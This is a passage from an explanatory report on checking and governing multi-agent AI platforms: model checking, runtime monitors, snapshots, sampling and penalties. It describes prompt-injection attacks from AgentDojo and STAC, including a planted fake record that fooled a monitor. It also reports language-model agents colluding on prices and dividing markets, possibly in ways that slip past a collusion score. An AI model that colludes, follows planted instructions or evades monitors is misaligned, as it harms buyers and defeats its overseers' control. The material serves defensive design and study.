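*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses model checking to improve the rules by which AI agents coordinate. A language model reads a task description, lists the agents, locks and message channels, and writes out each agent's steps. The model checker TLC then searches for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks still held or messages still unread at the end. If TLC finds a fault, the language model receives the counterexample and revises the steps.

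The method doesn't require anyone to predict what an agent will decide. If a reviewer may either approve a draft or ask for changes, the description includes both options and TLC explores both.

Xia and colleagues tested the system on 48 tasks with three to seven agents, such as writing a paper or running a factory. The first version passed for 30 tasks, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Only 4 of the 16 hardest tasks passed on the first attempt. The largest search covered 7.7 million states, and every final search took less than a minute.

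All nine tasks that involved only locks passed immediately, probably because locking files in a fixed order is a well-known remedy. Messages caused more problems. In six cases, a coordinating agent stopped after receiving the expected number of messages, but another agent had to repeat a failed step and sent an extra message that no agent would read. A designer could easily overlook this because it happens only when a step fails.

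The repairs also helped when language models carried out the tasks. For 15 tasks, Xia and colleagues compared a version that had failed the check with one that had passed. The share of runs in which agents got stuck fell from 31.1% to 14.1%, and average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was largest when the researchers deliberately made some steps fail.

Agents still got stuck in 14.1% of runs even though TLC had ruled out deadlock, partly because they received the verified steps as written instructions and did not always follow them in order. Software blocked messages and locks that weren't in the plan but didn't enforce the order of the steps. The 14.1% includes runs in which agents kept acting without making progress, which TLC did not check for. Some repairs also simplified the description because the search was taking too long, so the verified version left out behaviour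 that could occur in the real task.

### From a few agents to any number

TLC checked each task with a fixed number of agents and short message queues. A platform may have thousands of agents, and a protocol that works for a small group can fail for a larger one. For example, the three companies could never agree on internet routes, but two companies in the same kind of ring have a stable arrangement, so checking only two would not have revealed the problem.

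Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no program can decide, for every protocol, whether that protocol works with every number of agents. This is because n agents can imitate the first n steps of any computer program. If the agents break the platform's condition when that program finishes, the condition holds for every number of agents only if the program runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program runs forever.

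Proofs for particular protocols are still possible. The proof for the repaired computing pool holds for any number of agents because it examines one claim at a time, without listing the agents. An operator can therefore make a platform easier to verify by choosing rules that allow this kind of simple proof.

### What the description leaves out

A proof applies to the system as described, and a protocol description doesn't show what a language model will choose to do. TLC can explore both of a reviewer's listed options but would miss an unlisted one, such as editing the draft without telling the author. Dantas and colleagues note that methods for checking a plan in advance need an existing, finite plan. Language-model agents often plan as they go, in response to what they find.

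The written conditions may also be wrong, in which case a checker can correctly prove something the operator never intended. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning, though they consider this evidence very weak because it comes from a single benchmark. There is also little work on groups of agents. Of the seven checking and enforcement systems that Dantas and colleagues compared, only one addressed multiple agents, and only partly.

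Sometimes a proof depends on something that the platform doesn't enforce. The convergence argument for the radio arbiter, for instance, assumed that a feasibility test would block changes that the test didn't check. An operator can reduce this problem by proving conditions about the platform's own software and allowing for any request an agent might make. The pool's limit, for example, holds whether or not agents are honest, competent or trying to follow the rules. This approach works only for actions that pass through the software, and the operator has to monitor the rest.

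### What simulation adds

Simulation can show how agents behave, including choices that nobody put in the description. In TraceFix's simulated runs, agents still got stuck after the protocol had passed its check. Simulations can also estimate how often a failure happens and how much damage it does. In the simulated price war, the number of bankruptcies depended heavily on which language model ran the firms, and nobody could have learned this from the market rules alone.

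A simulation can't prove that a failure is impossible. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failures, an operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A platform with 10,000 similar episodes a day could still have up to about 30 failures daily. This estimate holds only if the real agents and conditions resemble the simulated ones.

Simulations are especially likely to miss rare coincidences. If a deadlock needs a sequence of events that occurs once in 100,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 runs will miss it. A model checker will find the deadlock if its search includes that sequence, however unlikely, but won't show how often it happens. If an agent in a failed simulation took a step that the model checker's description doesn't allow, the operator can add the step and repeat the search, or change the platform so that agents can't take it.

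Simulation results can also go out of date when an agent's owner changes its model or instructions. The operator then needs to run new simulations, whereas a proof about the pool's software remains valid as long as the software and the proof's assumptions stay the same.

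## What can be checked while the agents are running?

An operator needs a runtime monitor to see what agents are doing on the live platform, because neither a proof nor a simulation shows this. A runtime monitor is a program that receives events as they happen and reports or blocks violations of a stated condition. It follows only the order of events that occurs, while a model checker has to search every possible order.

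Suppose a platform has the rule "an agent may withdraw money from an account only if the account's owner has given approval in the last 24 hours". In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, this becomes

□ ∀a (withdraw(a) → ⧫[0,24] approve(a)).

Here □ means "at every moment", ∀a means "for every account a", the arrow means "if … then", and ⧫[0,24] means "at some time in the last 24 hours". The monitor only has to store the time of the latest approval for each account. When an agent tries to make a withdrawal, the monitor works out how old that approval is:

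| Hour | Event | Latest approval for that account | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Owner approves withdrawals from account 1 | New | – |
| 12 | Agent withdraws from account 1 | 12 hours old | Allowed |
| 20 | Agent withdraws from account 2 | None | Violation |
| 48 | Agent withdraws from account 1 | 48 hours old | Violation |
| 50 | Owner approves withdrawals from account 1 | New | – |
| 60 | Agent withdraws from account 1 | 10 hours old | Allowed |

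A filter that examines each action by itself can't enforce this rule, because the withdrawals at hours 12 and 48 are identical. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran a rule of the same form, about consent to data exports, on an existing monitor called MonPoly.

### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that can only watch an agent and halt it can enforce only safety properties, as Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). A safety property is a rule whose every violation happens at an identifiable point and cannot be repaired afterwards. The limit follows from three constraints on the monitor. It must evaluate each run on its own, without reference to other possible runs. If a run's first steps already break the rule, it must halt the run there, even if a later step might have put things right, because that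 step may never come. Finally, any rejection must come after a finite number of steps.

This kind of monitor can't enforce "every paid order is eventually delivered" because that is not a safety property. Schneider gives the example of a seller who, once a customer has paid, may take no action except providing the service. A monitor can block every other action the seller tries, but the seller can still take no action.

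A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. If the platform must serve every request within ten minutes, the monitor can only report a missed deadline, because it can't stop time from passing. It also can't prevent a hardware failure that leaves a computing pool overloaded.

A monitor that can take actions of its own can do more. For example, a platform that holds each payment until delivery can refund the buyer if the seller misses the deadline.

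Schneider's approach also requires that the monitor receive every relevant event and that the agent be unable to tamper with the monitor. A rule against sending messages after reading a confidential file works only if somebody has identified every way to send a message. Schneider warns that some of these ways may be deep in the system. An agent with command-line access may find many of them.

Several monitors can run at once and enforce all their rules, because halting a run never violates a safety property. But together they may block so many actions that the agents get nothing done.

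During a run, it may be too early to say whether an agent has broken a rule. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) distinguishes rules that an agent has broken for good from rules that it can still fulfil. If every refund request must get a response, an unanswered request is pending until the agent's session ends, when it becomes a violation. A platform that runs continuously has no such end, so the operator has to set a deadline.

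### Averages and comparisons

Some conditions apply to many runs together, so checking one run alone cannot show whether they are met. Suppose the average response time must be at most one second, and each of 100 runs contains one request. If 99 requests take half a second and one takes 40 seconds, the average is 0.895 seconds, which is within the limit. If two take 40 seconds and the other 98 take half a second, the average is 1.29 seconds, which is over it.

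*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a condition on the whole set of runs a system can produce. An operator can calculate yesterday's average from a log, but the log contains only the runs that happened. To judge the system as a whole, the operator has to treat those runs as a sample and allow for chance.

Some conditions involve a comparison between runs, so the log of one run is not enough to check them. Suppose a confidential file must not influence what an agent tells outsiders. The log of the real run doesn't show what the agent would have told them without the file. To estimate this, an operator can run copies of the agent with and without the file. A language model's answers can vary even when the input is the same, so it takes many runs of each kind to separate the file's influence from chance.

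### Taking a picture of a moving platform

A large platform runs on many computers that have no exact common clock, so a monitor can't read them all at the same instant. Suppose server 1 holds an account with 100 credits, server 2 holds an empty one, and the owner moves 40 credits from the first to the second. The total, including credits in transit, is always 100. But if a monitor reads server 1 before the credits leave and server 2 after they arrive, it gets 100 + 40 = 140. If it reads server 2 before they arrive and server 1 after they leave, it gets 0 + 60 = 60. Either result wrongly suggests that the invariant has been broken.

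Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), solved this problem without stopping the system. Their method uses markers, which are special messages that don't affect the computers' other work:

1. One computer records its own state. Before it sends anything else, it sends a marker on each of its outgoing connections.
2. When another computer receives its first marker, it records its own state and records the connection that brought the marker as empty. It then sends out markers in the same way.
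3. When a marker reaches a computer that has already recorded its state, the computer lists every message that has arrived on that connection since then. These messages were in transit.

Suppose server 2 starts a snapshot while the 40 credits are on their way to it. Server 2 records 0 credits and sends a marker to server 1, which records 60 and sends a marker back. Server 1 sent the 40 credits before this marker, so they arrive first, and server 2 records them as in transit. The total is 0 + 60 + 40 = 100. The method relies on connections that deliver every message in order.

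A snapshot may record a state that the platform was never in. Suppose two machines share a limit of 100 units, and each runs a job that uses 60. The first job happens to end just before the second begins, so total use never exceeds 60. A snapshot could still record the first machine before its job ends and the second after its job begins, giving a total of 120.

Even so, a recorded total of 120 is a useful warning. Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could have reached the recorded state from the state in which the snapshot began. An invariant has to hold in every state the platform can reach, so this total means the rules don't guarantee the limit. The rules may allow a violation even if a snapshot shows none.

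Snapshots are most reliable for what Chandy and Lamport call stable properties, which stay true once they become true. ("Stable" here doesn't mean that the system settles after a disturbance.) Deadlock is an example, as long as nobody intervenes. If a snapshot shows that two agents are each waiting for a file the other has locked, they are still deadlocked when the snapshot is complete. If it shows no deadlock, there was none when the snapshot began, but one may have formed since. A brief overload is not a stable property, so snapshots can miss it entirely.

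A snapshot also covers only what the computers record. In the first pool example, the danger came from what agent B had read and what it was about to do. The platform may have no record of either if B runs on another company's computers.

### Deciding with the information that has arrived

An agent often can't wait for a snapshot before deciding. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) provides a way to write rules that depend only on information that has already reached the agent.

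In Bollig's example, one agent tests a software change, another checks its security, and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge it into the shared code. The Committer may merge only if both checks concern the current version and neither has since found a problem. The condition on the tests is

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed).

S means "since", and @TestRunner refers to the latest event at the testing agent that the Committer has information about, directly or through another agent. The formula is true if the tests had passed by that event and the status had not been "failed" or "pending" since.

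To evaluate such rules, each agent keeps a count of the events it knows about at every other agent, along with the latest results. It attaches these counts and results to every message it sends. The receiver compares the counts with its own and keeps the newer information, so a late message can't replace new results with old ones. A computer-checked proof shows that each agent then evaluates its rules correctly given the information that has reached it.

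That information can still be out of date. If a later test fails but the Committer decides before the message arrives, the rule allows the merge. The rule couldn't have protected the pool either, because B's check would pass while news of A's claim was still in transit. Where two simultaneous actions can break a condition, agents still need allowances or a single component that approves claims.

The extra data also grows with the number of agents. In one of Bollig's tests, each message carried 1.1 kilobytes of monitoring data with two agents and 17 kilobytes with 32. At that rate, 10,000 agents would add about 5 megabytes to every message. A platform can save space by tracking only the agents its rules cover, but this doesn't help when a rule covers the whole population.

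### What the logs leave out

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well formal monitors detect attacks on AI agents by replaying logs from existing benchmarks. They didn't run any agents, so the results don't show how an agent would respond to being blocked. One benchmark, AgentDojo, plants malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, such as emails. Another, STAC, contains 483 attacks, each built from several steps that look harmless separately.

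The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out or changing a device's settings. The monitor flagged the harmful final step in 71.8% of the STAC attacks. It also flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but raised an alarm in 29.3% of AgentDojo runs that involved no attack.

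That false-alarm rate would overwhelm most operators. If a platform had a million sessions a day and one in 1,000 was an attack, the monitor would flag about 700 attacks and 293,000 harmless sessions daily, so only about one alarm in 420 would be real.

The main cause was missing information in the logs. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs recorded an approval, and none of the benchmarks recorded real times. Without approvals to find, the monitor flagged every risky action, which a keyword list could have done just as well. On banking tasks it detected 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs, because ordinary banking tasks involve making payments.

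Adding an "approval" column to the log wouldn't have helped, because in AgentDojo the user gives one instruction and the agent then works alone, so the user never has a chance to approve an action. Users and agents have longer conversations in another benchmark, τ-bench. In 52.5% of its runs, users gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything.

More specific rules worked better when the logs contained enough information. One rule flagged a payment only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account records. Flagging only these payments, instead of every payment, cut false alarms on banking tasks from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell from 79% to 70%. The false-alarm figures come from only 25 runs, but pooled results from many models also showed a clear improvement.

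An attacker could defeat this rule by planting one line that looked like an account record, which made the monitor accept 94% of the payments it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers then changed the rule to trust a recipient only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had actually made. This stopped the attack without changing detection or false alarms. An attacker who controlled the account system itself could still get through.

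Kekatos and colleagues recommend that logs record twelve facts about each event, including its time, who acted, which approval it relied on, and the state before and after. This kind of monitor would miss some harms even with a complete log. On a third benchmark, where most of the danger lay in the content of messages, such as bad advice or private information, the five rules detected only 23.6% of unsafe cases.

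### From one agent to a population

A monitor can be much more effective if its rules fit the task and it can look up the facts it needs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each action while a language model is still writing the command for it. If the action would break a rule, the model has to produce another.

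For example, a customer-service agent must identify a customer before opening an order, and the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C checks the history to confirm the identification and the shop's database to confirm who owns the order. On shopping and airline tasks from τ-bench, it raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The agents also completed slightly more tasks within the rules. Compliance reached 100% because the software rejects every action that breaks a written rule, so the figure doesn't show that the rules covered everything that mattered.

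Agent-C and the contracts of Xiao and colleagues monitor one agent's session at a time, which is not enough to check conditions on a whole platform. In the overfull pool, each agent followed its own rules, so a separate monitor for each would have found nothing wrong. The platform has to combine events from all the agents and apply rules to the combined record.

A monitor also has to deal with events that arrive late. Suppose a marketplace with 1,000 active agents allows at most 20% of them to cancel orders in any one minute. When the minute ends, the monitor has received cancellations from 190 agents, which is within the limit. Ten seconds later, a slow server reports cancellations from another 30, bringing the true figure to 22%. A monitor that checks the limit as soon as the minute ends will miss this violation. Waiting for late reports can catch it, but gives a rush to cancel more time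 to spread.

Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026), in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, use language models to turn plain-language descriptions of group rules into a form that a monitor can run. Their monitoring software can handle delayed events, and they stress that monitoring must work for large populations. But their main example is a debate between two opponents and a judge. An operator of a large platform would still need evidence that such rules work on thousands of agents with different owners and incomplete logs.

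### What a clean sample can show

Some checks, such as having a person decide whether a listing is misleading, take too much work to apply to every action. An operator can check a random sample instead, but finding no violations in a sample, as in a set of simulations, only puts an upper limit on the true violation rate.

Suppose a fraction p of all actions break a rule. The chance that n randomly chosen actions include no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

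(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a sample of 10,000 actions contains no violations, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. On a platform with 10 million actions a day, that would be 3,000 violations a day. The operator would need a sample of about 30 million actions with no violations, or three full days of traffic, to show that there is at most one violation a day.

The calculation assumes the check catches every violation. If it catches only 70% of them, as the monitor in the AgentDojo study did with attacks, the upper limit rises from 3,000 to about 4,300 violations a day.

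How the operator chooses the sample also matters. Suppose the 10,000 actions come from 100 randomly chosen agents, with 100 actions each. If some agents always break the rule and the rest never do, the sample contains only 100 independent pieces of evidence, so up to 3% of agents could be rule-breakers. If all agents are equally active, those rule-breakers could commit as many as 300,000 violations a day.

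Collective failures are even easier to miss. Two claims that together overfill a pool may each look correct, so a checker would need to see both to recognise the problem. If an operator samples one action in 1,000, the chance of the sample including both claims is one in a million. With 3,000 such pairs a day, the operator would expect to catch about one a year. Checking every agent's actions during sampled periods would be much more effective.

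### A check that expired before the change

A monitor can apply the right rule to accurate information and still fail if the situation changes before the action takes effect. Amazon's DynamoDB outage of October 2025 began this way. According to AWS, three copies of a program applied plans for the service's network addresses, working independently for reliability. Each copy checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in force. One copy was delayed because it had to retry several updates. By the time it reached the service's main address, another copy had installed a much newer plan and started a clean-up of old plans. The delayed copy did not repeat its check, so it replaced the newer plan with its own old one, which the clean-up then deleted.

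The deletion also prevented any of the three copies from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They identified the source of the problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after just over two and a half hours.

The programs used transactions to make sure each address received a complete plan, even if two copies tried to update it at once. But the check that the plan was newer happened earlier, outside the transaction. The clean-up deleted old plans without checking whether they were still in use.

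Two invariants would have prevented the failure: an older plan never replaces a newer one, and the plan in force always exists. The platform could enforce the first by comparing versions as part of the update itself, so that a plan goes in only if it is newer than the one it replaces at that moment. It could enforce the second by refusing to delete the plan in force. A monitor that only reported missing addresses could have alerted engineers sooner, but the service would already have been down.

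### Alert, throttle, halt or roll back

When a monitor detects a violation, or expects one, the best response depends on how fast the harm spreads and whether the response could cause harm of its own:

| Response | Safe when | Risky when |
|---|---|---|
| Alert a person | The person has time to act | Harm spreads within seconds, or false alarms hide the real ones |
| Throttle requests | Waiting does little harm | Agents repeat delayed requests, or an urgent task has to wait |
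| Halt an action or agent | The platform is safe if the agent stops at that point | The agent is halfway through a task or is keeping something running |
| Roll back a change | The platform can reverse all its effects | Others have relied on it, or it has effects outside the platform |

An alert doesn't interfere with agents, but it can come too late. In the AgentDojo logs, Kekatos and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm before the final harmful action in only 52.4% of successful attacks. In another 17.7%, the first alarm came at the final action, so only automatic blocking could have stopped it.

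Throttling helped Amazon's server-management software recover from its backlog, but it also caused customers' requests to fail after the software was working again. Engineers didn't remove the last limits until 1:50 p.m., more than eight hours after the software recovered. Elsewhere, they slowed background tasks to save capacity for requests that needed an immediate answer. AWS plans to make one of its throttles depend on the length of the queue, so that it limits new work only as much as necessary.

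Blocking a single action is usually less disruptive than halting an agent. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in simulated missions. The paper's system tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the result satisfies the rules. In about four out of five cases where the system blocked an action, the agent still found an acceptable way to finish.

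Halting many components at once can do more harm than the original fault. During the Amazon outage, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service, leaving some applications without enough capacity. A faulty check can also block legitimate users. Amazon's customer-support site was designed to keep working if its account-information system failed to respond, but that system responded with invalid information, and the site locked customers out. An operator therefore has to decide in advance what should happen when the monitor is wrong.

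Rolling back a change is safe only while its effects are reversible. A platform can restore an overwritten meter reading if it has kept the old one, but it can't unsend an email. Payments become harder to reverse once the recipient spends the money. Suppose agent A mistakenly pays 40 to agent B, whose account was empty, and B spends 30 of it. Taking back the full 40 would leave B with −30 and break the rule that no balance may fall below zero. Reversing a payment is itself an action, so the platform has to check it against the same conditions when it takes effect.

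## Why would agents keep to the rules when breaking them pays?

A platform's software can block some violations, but it can't stop a seller from describing a product falsely or two sellers from secretly dividing a market between them. For actions like these, the operator can only try to make breaking the rule unprofitable. This works only if the agent notices that the violation is unprofitable and responds to that, whereas a software block works whatever the agent wants.

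### How large a penalty has to be

An agent that compares expected gains will keep to a rule if the chance of detection, p, times the penalty, S, exceeds the gain, g:

pS > g.

If an agent gains 50 by breaking a rule and the platform detects 20% of violations, the penalty must be above 50/0.2 = 250 to make violations unprofitable on average. If the platform takes back the gain, that counts as 50 of the penalty, so the fine on top only needs to be above 200.

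Raising a penalty is usually easier than detecting more violations, but an agent can't lose more than it has. If its owner has deposited only 100 with the platform, the platform must detect at least half of all violations.

A larger penalty also does more harm when the platform imposes it by mistake. Suppose the platform wrongly penalises 5% of agents that kept to the rule. Breaking the rule then raises the chance of a penalty by only 15 percentage points, from 5% to 20%, so the penalty must exceed 50/0.15, or about 333, to outweigh the gain of 50. An honest agent loses about 17 each time on average, and may leave the platform if it earns less than that.

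### Agents that punish each other

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly may not need a platform to punish cheating, because they can do it themselves. The standard model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. After every round, the same two players meet again with probability w.

In 1981, the political scientist Robert Axelrod called a strategy "collectively stable" if no single agent can do better by using a different strategy when everyone else uses this one. His best-known example is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. An agent facing tit for tat has three patterns to consider:

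| Behaviour against tit for tat | Earnings per round | Expected total | No better than cooperating if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 3/(1 − w) | – |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 5 + w/(1 − w) | w ≥ 1/2 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 5/(1 − w²) | w ≥ 2/3 |

More complicated behaviour can't do better than the best of these, because tit for tat reacts only to the last move. The last row gives the strictest condition. Multiplying 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5/(1 − w²) by 1 − w² gives 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, so w must be at least 2/3. Tit for tat is therefore collectively stable if two agents meet for at least three rounds on average. Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, summarised the general result by saying that cooperation is stable when "the shadow of the future" is long enough.

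Collectively stable behaviour isn't necessarily good. If everyone always defects, a lone cooperator earns 0 in its first round and never catches up, so defection is collectively stable too. A small group playing tit for tat can still outperform the defectors if its members deal with each other often enough. When w is 0.9, tit for tat earns 30 against itself and 9 against a defector, while defectors earn 10 from each other. The group therefore does better than the defectors if more than 1/21 (about 5%) of its dealings are internal.

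Cooperation that looks secure can also weaken unnoticed. Collective stability requires only that a newcomer do no better than everyone else, so a newcomer that does equally well can spread by chance, which may change which other strategies succeed. In reply to Axelrod, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) applied a stricter test in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* and showed that no pure strategy (one that never chooses at random) is safe from this.

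Suppose some agents in a tit-for-tat population become more forgiving and retaliate only after two defections in a row. Everyone still cooperates, so the change isn't visible. Then an agent arrives that defects once and plays tit for tat afterwards. Ordinary tit-for-tat players and the new agent take turns retaliating, which earns the ordinary players about 23.7 when w is 0.9. The forgiving agents overlook the first defection and earn 27, so tit for tat declines relative to them. This happens whenever w is above 2/3, which is also when tit for tat is collectively stable.

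A later paper, *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, found, however, that a pure strategy can pass the stricter test if players sometimes make mistakes and the strategy is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Tit for tat fails this condition when w is above 2/3, because after one accidental defection two players using it retaliate in turn, and either would do better to forgive.

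On a platform with thousands of agents, two agents may never meet again, so w is close to zero for any pair. A shared record of conduct can replace repeated meetings, because an agent's future partners can then punish it for what it did to others.

### Sellers that cooperate against buyers

The prospect of future dealings also helps sellers to keep prices high. Suppose n sellers charge the same high price and split a profit of M each round. A seller that undercuts the rest takes all of M once, but then the others cut their prices too and nobody earns anything. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if

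M/[n(1 − w)] ≥ M,

which means that w must be at least 1 − 1/n. The threshold is 1/2 for two sellers and 7/8 for eight, so larger cartels are harder to sustain.

Anthropic ran pricing experiments with groups of three to eight agents that paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel to talk in, they began to collude almost immediately. One pointed out in the first round that a price war would destroy everyone's margin, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

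Anthropic treats both results as collusion, but the first is much stronger evidence of it. Sellers also end up with identical prices when they compete until nobody can cut further, and Anthropic doesn't report how far the matched prices were above cost. The result does show that closing private channels won't stop agents from coordinating. Public listings let buyers compare prices, but they also let sellers see at once when a rival has undercut them.

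### Fines for dividing a market

A cartel with steady prices and accurate records can pass most tests of a platform's stability, so an operator may have to penalise collusion directly. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fines work better than a written ban.

Two firms, each run by a language model, decided every round how much to make of two products. A product's price fell as the firms made more of it. Each firm could make one of the products at a cost of 40 instead of 50, and could make at most 100 units in total. The agents saw past prices, quantities and profits and kept notes on their strategy, but couldn't message each other.

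The firms can profit by dividing the market, so that each makes only the product that costs it less to produce. The study replicates a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, where the price was 100 minus half of total output. With those figures, competing firms each earn about 1,444 a round and sell at 63.3. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of one product, sells them at 70 and earns 1,800.

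Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three sets of rules. Under the first, nothing restrained the firms. Under the second, each prompt contained a notice that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that the authorities might be monitoring them. The third used a "governance graph", a published list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. It worked as follows:

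1. **Detection:** A program checked public data for four signs of collusion: firms changing output in the same direction at once, differences between firms disappearing, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product.
2. **Escalation:** A second program moved suspect firms from "active" to "warning", then "fined", then "suspended". It could make only the moves on the published list, and it recorded each one in a permanent log.
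3. **Sanctions:** Fines rose from 35% of a round's profit to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could produce nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.
4. **Recovery:** Warnings expired after a time. Two rounds of better conduct earned a credit that could lower the fine by one level.
5. **Notices:** Every round, each firm learned its own status, its rival's status and how to recover.

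The programs never changed the quantities a firm chose. They relied on the paper's deterrence condition, pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of a fine, S is the size of the fine, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. In the example above, Δπ is about 356 a round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which deters collusion only if the chance of a fine is above 56%. At the 100% rate, a 20% chance is enough.

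The researchers ran each set of rules 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. They scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe):

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

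The governance graph lowered the average score in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect. Under the ban, the score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

Most agents did not obey from the start. The programs issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one sanction. The first sanction took effect around round five on average. The agents seem to have changed course after penalties, or at least after warnings of them.

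The study's main weakness is that its sanctions targeted nearly the same things that its collusion score measured. Two of the four signs that could trigger a sanction were one firm's dominance of a product and a firm's concentration on one product. The collusion score consists entirely of these two measures, compared with their levels under competition. The notices even included an instruction to "diversify across commodities", and diversifying directly improves the score.

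Firms could follow that advice and still overcharge. Suppose each makes 30 units of both products. Total output of each product is then 60 and the price is 70, the same as when they divided the market. Each firm earns 1,500, which is still more than it would earn by competing. But the score would be 0, because neither firm dominates or specialises. The detection program might pick up that the firms had become too similar, but the score would not show it.

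We can't tell whether this happened, because the published results don't include prices or what buyers paid. Lower profits aren't enough to show it, since fines account for part of the fall. The comparison between the ban and the graph is also imperfect, because firms under the graph received specific advice and a report on their conduct every round, as well as fines. A version with the advice and reports but no fines would show how much the fines contributed.

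Extending the result to large markets raises further problems. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list the two-firm setting as a limitation and plan to test three or more. With two firms, a program has only one pair to examine, but a market of 1,000 sellers has 499,500. A program that wrongly flags one innocent pair in 1,000 each round would raise about 500 false alarms per round. Sellers may also change output together for innocent reasons, such as a rise in the price of electricity.

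Measures of concentration would miss a large cartel of equal sellers, just as they miss a cartel of five, though the cartel threshold of 1 − 1/n suggests that so many sellers would find it harder to collude. A fine works only if the firm can't close its account and come back under another name, which no firm could do in this experiment.

### Starting again under a new name

Reputation can deter cheating because an agent with a bad record loses future business. But this works only if the agent can't easily replace its record. Honesty pays if

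value of the present identity > one-off gain + value of a fresh identity − cost of resetting.

Suppose an established seller expects to earn 400 in future if it stays honest. It could instead gain 150 from a fraud, open a new account for 20 and earn 300 with it. Cheating is worth 150 + 300 − 20 = 430, so the seller cheats. If the platform restricts new accounts so that a seller can earn only 240 with one, cheating is worth 370 and the seller stays honest. But the restriction costs every honest newcomer 60. The platform can avoid that loss by requiring a verified owner for each account and carrying the owner's record over to any new one, which affects only owners with a bad record.

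In Agent Bazaar's used-car market, the dishonest operator's new accounts started with better reputations than the ones they replaced, which made a new identity more valuable than the old one.

A good reputation can even make cheating more tempting. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation attracts business. In each period, the agent can either serve its customers for a fee or take their money and start again. A better reputation gives the agent more future income to lose by cheating, but also more money to steal.

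For example, suppose an agent earns a fee of 6% on the money it handles and could steal 70% of it, as in the paper's main numerical example. The agent values each period's income at 90% of the previous period's, so a permanent income is worth ten times one period's fees. A new identity costs 50. Leaving aside what the agent would earn under that identity, its choices are:

| Money handled per period | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating |
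|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 70 − 50 = 20 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 700 − 50 = 650 |

The small agent stays honest and the large one cheats. In general, if θ is the share an agent can steal, f is its fee and β is the value it places on the next period's income relative to this one's, temptation grows with reputation when

θ > f/(1 − β).

This result holds when reputations change slowly. Here f/(1 − β) is 0.6, which is less than 0.7. If the agent were more patient, with β at 0.95, f/(1 − β) would be 1.2, and a better reputation would make the agent more reliable.

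One remedy is staking, where an agent deposits money that it loses if it cheats. If the large agent must deposit 20% of what it handles, the value of cheating falls from 650 to 450. Honesty also becomes less valuable, because the agent can't use the deposit for anything else. If that costs it 3% of the deposit per period, its income falls from 60 to 54 and honesty is worth 540, which is now more than cheating.

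The model assumes that the platform always seizes the deposit after a fraud. If the platform seizes it only with probability p, a deposit of K lowers the value of cheating by pK and the value of honesty by 10 × 0.03K = 0.3K. The deposit therefore helps only if p is above 30%. If the platform catches 20% of frauds in time, a larger deposit makes cheating more attractive relative to honesty.

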